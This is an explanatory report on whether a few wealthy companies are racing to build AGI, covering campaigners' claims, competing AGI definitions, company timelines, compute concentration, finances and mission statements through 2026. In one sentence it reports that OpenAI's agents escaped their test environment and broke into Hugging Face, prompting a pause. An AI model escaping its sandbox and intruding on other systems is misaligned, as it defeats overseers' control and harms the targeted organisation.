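# Are a few wealthy companies racing to build AGI as fast as possible? The claim, the companies' timelines and expert forecasts

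## The claim and the words it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, when he wrote about fully automated military production, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it from about 2002. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Several large companies, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have since said they aim to build AGI. Since early 2023, campaigners, journalists and some of the companies' own staff have claimed that a few very rich companies are racing to build AGI as fast as they can, and that most people do not know it.

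### How people put it

One of the earliest versions of the claim is *AGI in sight*, a post that staff at Conjecture, a small AI safety company, published in February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They named DeepMind, OpenAI and a start-up, Adept, and wrote that whatever the companies' motives, "they are racing for AGI". They saw a significant probability of AGI within five years, and added that people who heard their view "reliably get surprised". They wanted readers to question people at the laboratories about racing and safety plans, and to pass on the answers. They also warned readers to treat the post as biased, since others could see Conjecture as a competitor. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the post also appeared, granted some chance of AGI within five years, but gave a median of eight or nine years and saw several large obstacles that Conjecture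 had dismissed.

The best-known version, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), appeared a month later as an open letter, which more than 31,000 people have signed. The signatories described laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race" and objected to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders". They asked for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. They described the race as one towards "ever more powerful digital minds", and the main text mentions AGI only when citing a statement by OpenAI.

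Two years later, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, made AGI the centre of the argument. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) blamed the race on the "economic incentives of a few huge technology companies". He wants legal caps on the computing power developers may use, and strict liability for those who build highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems. *The Race to AGI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, describes those racing as "a tiny minority" and urges readers to press their representatives for regulation. ControlAI goes further than Aguirre in its Canadian campaign, whose *Campaign Statement* calls for an international prohibition on superintelligence.

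Press versions of the claim are blunter. In Maclean's article *AI Is About to Outthink Humans*, Christopher DiCarlo, who has written a book on the subject, described "a handful of techbro billionaires" as being in the race and called for public pressure and new laws. Truthdig's early 2024 essay *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* listed DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, "all of which are backed by billions of dollars", and called for them to prove their systems safe or stop. The Spectator Australia uses the words "as fast as possible", but only to describe Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. It contrasts both men with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI because they thought Altman was moving too quickly.

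By 2026, people inside the companies were making the claim. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help with pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who stayed in his post, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes.

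Unlike most of the campaigners of 2023, these insiders know the pace of work first-hand. Their employers also have an interest in how the public sees them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, responded to the September warnings by pointing to OpenAI's lobbying against mandatory audits. Believing there is a race also doesn't commit anyone to slowing it. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said America could not pause because China would not.

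### Six claims in one

The full claim has six parts, and each could be true while another is false.

| Part | A wording that carries it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Few developers | Aguirre: "a few huge technology companies" | Many developers with models close to the best |
| Wealthy | Truthdig: "backed by billions of dollars" | Leading models from developers with small budgets |
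| Aiming at AGI | Conjecture: "racing for AGI" | Leading companies with other goals, or with different goals under one name |
| Racing | Future of Life Institute: "out-of-control race" | Companies that set their pace without regard to rivals |
| As fast as possible | The Spectator Australia: "accelerating as fast as possible" | Delays that a company chose when it could have gone on |
| Little known | Maclean's: "If you haven't heard of" AGI | Polls in which most people know of the effort |

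Racing is different from going as fast as possible. Two companies can race each other while a chip shortage slows them both, and a company with no rivals can still work at full speed. The phrase "as fast as possible" also has more than one meaning. If it means as fast as engineering and money permit, a voluntary pause makes the claim false for the company that paused, at least while the pause lasts. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in August 2026, after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. If the phrase means as fast as a company's own safety rules allow, almost any developer fits it, which makes the claim much weaker.

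The last part is similarly ambiguous. Conjecture's listeners were surprised at how near AGI might be and how badly safety work was going. DiCarlo allowed for readers who had never heard the term. ControlAI (2026), in a report on its own lobbying, complained that most decision-makers and most of the public still don't know that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Someone may know that OpenAI wants to build AGI but know nothing about the warnings, so a poll on one of these points does not show whether people know about the others.

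### The vocabulary

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training program adjusts gradually until the model scores well. *Compute* is the computing power used to train a model and then to run it. Researchers measure training compute by counting additions and multiplications. In early 2025, Aguirre estimated that models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ of these operations to train. He reckoned that the same work would take everyone on Earth around a billion years if each person did one operation every five seconds without a break.

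The largest share of compute goes to *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text, image or sound in an enormous body of data. Developers then refine the model, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Compute on this scale is expensive, which is why the claim tends to describe the companies as both "few" and "wealthy".

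A *frontier company* is a developer whose best models are the most capable in the world or close to it. The number of frontier companies depends on how far behind the leader a company can be and still qualify, and on how one treats *open-weight models* such as Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download and run. Publishing weights lets many more people use a strong model, but does much less to increase the number who could afford to train one.

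*Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Many of the speakers above expect it to follow quickly from AGI through *recursive self-improvement*, a loop in which AI helps build a better AI, which helps build the next. ControlAI argues that a system that can do any intellectual work can do AI research, and that because software is cheaper and more efficient than brains, AI would improve faster than people could manage. This argument leaves open how much the supply of chips and the time that experiments take would slow the loop. The loop could also start before AGI, with a system that is good at AI research and mediocre at everything else.

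Researchers who survey their colleagues often avoid the term AGI and ask about two other thresholds. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* (FAOL) is reached when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents expect FAOL much later than HLMI, although the two should arrive at about the same time because occupations are made up of tasks. Both thresholds concern what is feasible, so they could be met before any employer has replaced a worker.

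### One model, several definitions

AGI has no agreed definition, which mattered when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, and that its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words of that headline. Brockman believed the model met the bar for AGI, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Days earlier, Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

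The published scores partly support Brockman's claim. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares them with the charter. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows of several steps. It can do a good deal of office work once someone gives it a goal. But the scores cannot establish whether it outperforms people at *most* paid work, because they include no human results for comparison.

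ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of general intelligence, defines AGI without economic terms, as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 99.9% when the model could keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With its reasoning preserved, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, though ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to separate people from machines. ARC Prize still wrote "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the world outside them, and the definition covers *any* skill.

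*Position* (2023), by Google DeepMind researchers, described AGI as at least as capable as a human at most tasks, without the charter's requirement of autonomy. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems at or above top expert level in essentially all cognitive tasks. No single person meets that standard, and Astra's office scores do not reach it. Aguirre's "weak" AGI needs only average human performance across many tasks, and he gave that label to models such as OpenAI's o1 well before Astra. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had likewise argued, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that the chatbots of their day had the most important parts of AGI.

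AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a report that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to define AGI financially, as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Brockman told reporters at the Astra briefing that AGI no longer triggers anything in a contract and is now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this remark as proof that AGI had become a marketing term.

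Astra is therefore AGI on Brockman's reading of the charter and on Aguirre's weak definition, but not on Aguirre's definition of full AGI. ARC Prize declines to call it AGI. Because these definitions differ, two forecasters who name the same year may be predicting quite different machines.

### Three things called a timeline

People in the field use "timeline" to mean three different things. A *forecast* is a belief about when AGI will exist. A *target* is a goal that a company sets itself. A *schedule* is the set of dates when a company plans to train and release its models. A company that expects AGI in 2028 may not have planned for it, and it may schedule a training run for the spring that it doesn't expect to produce AGI. A missed target doesn't necessarily mean that a forecast was wrong, because managers often set targets that they think they will probably miss.

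One pair of dates has been used in all three senses. In autumn 2025 Altman said that OpenAI's targets were to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes his warning that "We may totally fail at this goal". A reporter at The Information, who heard Pachocki give the same dates in the livestream, treated them as a forecast, calling them a "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI expects to have. A year later, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* reported that the project was "on schedule".

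In September 2026, OpenAI still described its targets as goals. It announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its target of building a research intern. This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Meeting the first target is some reason to take the second more seriously, but it doesn't show how likely OpenAI is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would also be wrong to quote that goal as OpenAI's date for AGI, because the charter defines AGI as able to do most economically valuable work, not just one occupation.

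Speakers, as well as reporters, can slide from describing a plan to making a forecast. Truthdig quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, recalling that in 2010 the founders thought of the company as "a 20-year project", which would run to 2030. He then said that it was on track, and that he would not be surprised by "AGI-like systems within the next decade". He made that forecast in early 2024, so it ran to 2034, and "would not be surprised" is a much weaker claim than "expect".

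## How many companies are at the frontier, and how much money and computing power they have

Frontier models depend on three kinds of company. A few developers train them, a few cloud companies own most of the data centres where they run, and chip companies supply the processors. Google trains models, owns data centres and designs chips. OpenAI and Anthropic train models but rent nearly all their compute.

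### The developers

The research group Epoch AI measures compute in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the computing power of all a company's chips. With a million of them, a developer could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.6 million. DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI, since its figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI's figure is more certain because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw. That capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and because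 the chips also improved, OpenAI's computing power grew roughly 17-fold.

These five are not a full list of frontier companies, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far. Computing power is also an unreliable guide to how good a company's models are. Meta had more than 80% as much computing power as Anthropic, yet in May 2026 it was still spending heavily to catch up.

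Revenue is more concentrated than compute. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to make up most of the market for frontier AI, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Every other company whose main business is developing models, including Mistral and the Chinese laboratories, was bringing in less than $1 billion a year in revenue, according to the latest available figures. The comparison excludes Google and Meta because they have other businesses.

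### The owners of the data centres

Two measures show how concentrated the ownership of compute is. The *four-firm share* adds the percentage shares of the four largest companies. The *Herfindahl–Hirschman index* squares every company's percentage share and adds the squares, which gives large companies extra weight. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score.

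Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute at the end of 2025. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives rounded figures for the five largest American owners, from which their shares can be calculated.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 625 |
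| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% | 25 |
| Together | 14.25 million | 71.25% | 1,239 |

The four largest owners hold 66.25% of the world's AI compute, about two-thirds. The top five contribute 1,239 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. The remaining 28.75% of compute adds almost nothing if it is spread among many tiny owners, and about 140 points if each of its owners is as big as Oracle. The index is therefore between about 1,240 and 1,380, roughly what it would be with seven or eight equal owners. American antitrust agencies call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above that, so ownership of compute is moderately concentrated. It is also becoming more concentrated, since Epoch AI found that the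 same five companies held 63% at the start of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025.

Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the four largest American owners, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This figure excludes smuggled chips and any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The index for the developers depends heavily on how the market is defined, so people can honestly quote very different figures. If the five American developers are the whole market, their shares are 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%, and the index is about 2,220. That counts as highly concentrated, but five equal companies would score 2,000, so most of the result comes from counting only five. If the market is instead all compute in operation, the five have 38% between them, and their squared shares add up to only about 325. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use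 most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts that total at 16 million H100-equivalents, a rough figure because new chips take months to install. Much of the compute the five don't have goes to smaller developers, cloud customers and Instagram's recommendation systems.

OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of that stock and kept outgrowing it at the same rate, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. It presents this as a naive illustration, and the two companies would need to find the money and the chips.

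### The chip makers

Nvidia designed the chips that provide over 66% of AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). That share alone adds more than 4,300 points to the concentration index for chip design, which puts the index far above the middle band whatever shares Nvidia's competitors hold. Manufacturing is even more concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-speed memory that the chips need. Huawei, which supplied about 6% of AI chips in 2025, has its own manufacturing chain because American export controls cut it off from TSMC.

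Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-speed memory and advanced chip packaging, by value, in 2025. Four or five customers account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Chip production is more concentrated in a few companies than any other part of the industry, although TSMC and ASML are not trying to build AGI.

### The money going in

In April 2026 the four largest owners of computing power told investors how much they expected to spend on buildings and equipment that year, most of it for AI. Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion, Microsoft $190 billion, Alphabet (Google's owner) $180–190 billion, and Meta $125–145 billion, according to AllMind AI's *'Magnificent 7' earnings rush reveals AI spending surge*. The widely quoted total of $725 billion adds up the top of each range, while the low ends add up to $695 billion. Fortune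 (2026) reported that Alphabet's finance chief said the company's spending would rise significantly again in 2027.

Even these companies are close to spending more than their businesses bring in. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 projection that the capital spending of the four, plus Oracle, would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, bring in partners or draw on savings.

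AI companies also raise money from outside investors, and most of it goes to American companies. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The Chinese figure probably understates what the country spends, because it excludes the large sums that Chinese governments put into technology through state "guidance funds". It also excludes what large companies such as Alibaba spend on AI from their other profits. American companies spend even more in this way, so the missing state money matters more when comparing the two countries.

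### How wealthy the companies are

Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, less than half of Nvidia's profit.

OpenAI's share of the $27 billion was $10 billion, and it made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026). On those figures, it spent about two dollars for each dollar it earned. Brockman, its president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount. The $50 billion is about equal to OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November.

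Anthropic was in a similar position until recently. For 2025 it projected a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to figures Epoch AI took from The Information. Its revenue then rose to $11 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. In the first half of 2026 it had adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its revenue lead over OpenAI is smaller than it looks because, as You and Bye point out, when a customer buys a model through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its own share.

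In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, in the largest such sale in history. Anthropic (2026) reported that it received $91.6 billion from the public and another $26 billion from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other suppliers, before fees. The price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, the company had promised to pay about $900.9 billion for compute and infrastructure over the coming years, including $70.7 billion within twelve months. The money raised exceeds the first year's payments by about $47 billion but covers only about 13% of the total. Anthropic has to keep growing very fast, or keep raising money, to pay the rest.

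"Wealthy" is accurate for Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which built their fortunes on other products. OpenAI and Anthropic also have enormous sums to spend, but much of the money comes from investors who expect to get it back. Truthdig's phrase "backed by billions of dollars" fits them well. They can outspend almost anyone, but they can also run short quickly if investors lose confidence.

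### Who owns whom

The investors include the developers' competitors and suppliers. Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.7%, Asianet Newsable reported. Both companies rent compute to Anthropic, and Google's DeepMind competes with it. Google agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $40 billion more, of which $30 billion depends on milestones, according to Nolan (2026). Microsoft, OpenAI's longest-standing large backer, committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, and Nvidia committed $10 billion. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, though later fundraising may have changed that stake. SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI, has rented an entire data centre and part of another to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

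In terms of formal control, these links do not change the number of decision-makers. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. A company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect most of the board. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board. Neither Google nor Microsoft can order the developer it has invested in to start or stop a training run.

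Suppose instead that we count two companies as one whenever either owns a large stake in the other. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all own part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so all five count as one group. Only Meta and SpaceX are outside it, which reduces the five American developers to three. Merging companies with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. Treating just DeepMind and Anthropic as one developer would add 2 × 25.8 × 19.4, or about 1,000 points, raising the index from 2,220 to 3,220.

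That second method goes too far, since a 14% stake without votes is far from a merger. But counting only voting rights overlooks the influence of suppliers. Anthropic cannot train a model without chips that Google, Amazon and others own, and a supplier can raise its price or refuse to expand a contract. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reduced this risk by adding suppliers. OpenAI began with Microsoft and now also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. The cloud companies also work with more than one developer. SemiAnalysis notes that Amazon's cloud now sells OpenAI's models and Microsoft's sells Claude. The most defensible count is probably five American developers that decide what to train and when, and a smaller set of cloud companies whose consent they need for the largest projects.

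### How far behind the others are

The leaders are very close together. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In the September 2026 results in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of both OpenAI models on software engineering. With overall scores this close, either company could expect to lose the lead if it delayed briefly.

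Open-weight models are further behind, by months rather than years. In October the best of them on Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the leading closed models from six or seven months earlier. The lag may differ for other skills. Later that month another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and published its weights in November. By early December it led open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October.

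Amazon followed with an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Ergo is weak evidence that outsiders can reach the frontier, because Amazon owns an eighth of the world's AI compute and is a leading shareholder in Anthropic.

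Moonshot and Z.ai are much better evidence, because Chinese developers have so little money and computing power. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Even with those and its official purchases, the whole country has less than a tenth of the world's computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to a study in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. If a few hundred thousand chips and modest revenues are enough to stay within seven months of the leaders, great wealth is less necessary than the claim implies.

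There may be only two or three frontier companies if the term covers only those within a few weeks of the leader. If it covers those up to seven months behind, it includes several Chinese companies as well as the American ones, and the total could approach ten. That is still few compared with most industries, but the companies are spread over at least two countries, and some are not especially rich.

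### Cheap imitation and an expensive frontier

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of using AI of a given quality has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. From these figures alone, one might expect money to stop mattering soon.

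The cost of building the best model has risen. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubles only every two and a half years, which is growth of about 1.32 times a year. If both trends hold, the computing bill for the largest training run will grow nearly fourfold every year (5 ÷ 1.32).

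These trends are compatible because the falling price is for running a model that reaches a fixed score, while the rising one is for training a model that beats all earlier models, a standard that goes up each time a company meets it. A developer six and a half months behind is trying to match what the leaders achieved when, on the fivefold trend, the largest training runs used about 40% as much compute as they do now. It can also use any better methods and chips that have appeared since.

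Followers also save on research. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes the run that produces a finished model as the last step in a long series of experiments. Those experiments use most of the research compute, and many lead nowhere. A company that can see from a competitor's product that an approach works can skip some of them. It can also read published papers, study open-weight models and train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called *distillation*. The saving is limited, because Epoch AI's new evidence, from the accounts of the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, indicates that even companies behind the frontier use more of their research compute for exploring than for the final run.

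Cheap imitation lets many companies offer what only the leaders could offer half a year earlier, and it leaves the leaders less time to earn back their costs. It does less to increase the number of companies that can advance the frontier, because someone still has to develop the original and pay for the failed experiments. That would change if a follower found a much cheaper method of its own, or if the leaders' training runs stopped growing, which would give the others a fixed target.

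## Whether the companies share the goal of building AGI

Nearly all the leading developers say they want to build AGI, or describe a goal that would meet most definitions of it. They disagree about what to call it, whom it should serve and how much it should do without people.

### What the companies say they want

OpenAI said in its 2018 charter, before it had a product to sell, that it would "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

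OpenAI's tax filings used to describe its mission in several sentences. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that in 2024 the company cut the description to one sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", which doesn't mention safety. Gioino (2026) linked the deletion to OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. The remaining sentence is almost identical to the mission sentence in OpenAI's charter, which never mentioned safety either. But the charter covered safety in a separate section, and the filings no longer have an equivalent.

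In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles*, which Euronews (2026) read as making AGI just one part of a wider business. However, Altman (2026) kept the mission sentence and wrote that the goal was "to put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". He left out the charter's promise to help a rival. Instead, he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on safety problems before going further. This commitment is vaguer and has no trigger, although the charter is still on OpenAI's website.

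Six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) named three main goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". In 2018 OpenAI had written about AGI as something one project would reach first, but by 2026 it was also describing AGI as a product for everyone.

Other companies have changed their wording too.

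| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2018: "directly build safe and beneficial AGI" | June 2026: "a personal AGI" for everyone | From building AGI to distributing it |
| Google DeepMind | From 2010: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else | Since the 2023 merger with Google Brain: build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | AGI has moved from the motto to the research papers |
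| Anthropic | 2023: "advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | October 2024: "powerful AI" | A vague term has become a specific one |
| Meta | January 2024: build general intelligence and make it open source | July 2025: "personal superintelligence" for everyone | A higher goal, with less promised about openness |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | July 2023: understand the true nature of the universe | February 2026: the same, plus spreading consciousness to the stars | A grander version of the same goal |
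| Microsoft | For years: "empower every person and every organization" | November 2025: "humanist superintelligence" | A new goal for one team, beside the old mission |
| Amazon | 2023: a model-building group named AGI | December 2024: a new AGI laboratory, to build agents that act in the digital and physical worlds | The name has stayed, with a more practical aim |
| DeepSeek | May 2023: AGI, according to its founder, Liang Wenfeng | December 2024: "the ultimate goal of AGI" | None |
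| Alibaba | February 2025: AGI as the primary objective | September 2025: artificial superintelligence, with AGI as a step towards it | A higher goal |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and too closely tied to science fiction. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* nevertheless describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The system could work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and its owner could run millions of copies. This standard is higher than the one in OpenAI's charter and close to what Aguirre calls full AGI. Google DeepMind's researchers use the term AGI freely. Their 2025 paper on AGI safety concerns systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

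Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, whereas Meta would give it to individuals to pursue their own aims. OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki have since rejected full automation too, calling it unfulfilling and dangerous, and the two companies now make similar promises about who will benefit. Keeping either promise would still require highly general AI, because an assistant that can help anyone with anything has to be able to do nearly everything.

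Microsoft is the clearest exception among the large companies. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report to shareholders, lists three ambitions for research and development: to reinvent business productivity, build cloud computing and make personal computing more engaging. AGI is not among them. But Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, formed a superintelligence team in November 2025. He wants systems that stay under human control and concentrate on problems such as medical diagnosis, and he rejected the idea of a race to AGI. Amazon's position is also mixed, because its AGI laboratory works on agents that use computers for people, a much narrower aim than the laboratory's name suggests.

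The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are as explicit as OpenAI about wanting to build AGI. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2023 that it would work on AGI rather than on applications. Alibaba is a shopping and cloud company. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, named AGI as its main objective when he announced about $53 billion of spending on AI and cloud computing over three years. Companies outside Silicon Valley, and companies without the most computing power, therefore share the goal.

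### Whether they act on it

The companies' huge spending on chips doesn't by itself show that they are trying to build AGI, since a company that only wanted to sell the best coding assistant would also need a great many chips. Choices that would make little sense without the goal of AGI are stronger evidence.

OpenAI gave up generating video in 2026. Greg Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate about how far text models could go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI". He also said that OpenAI lacked the compute even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Concentrating on text models is consistent with a plan to build AGI, but also with an ordinary business plan, since both priorities are products.

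OpenAI's first goal, an automated AI researcher, is better evidence that it is trying to build AGI, because a company content to sell office software would have less reason to start there. OpenAI itself would be the most important user. Altman and Pachocki expect AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and they wrote that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff.

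Hiring also suggests that the companies share this goal, though less clearly. In 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta then offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. Amazon hired David Luan and much of his team from Adept, which had been trying to build AGI with far less money than Amazon had and was one of the three companies that Conjecture had accused of racing in 2023. Luan went on to lead Amazon's AGI laboratory in San Francisco.

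### The contract that mentioned AGI

For almost seven years, AGI also had a legal meaning in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, the companies agreed that Microsoft could commercialise only OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI reached AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

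The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which is almost word for word the charter's. The definition left a lot open to dispute because it didn't specify which work counted as economically valuable, or by how much the system had to outperform people at it. OpenAI also stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft stood to lose.

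Under a later agreement, from 2023, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total, according to documents that The Information described in December 2024. OpenAI would not necessarily have had to earn that much first.

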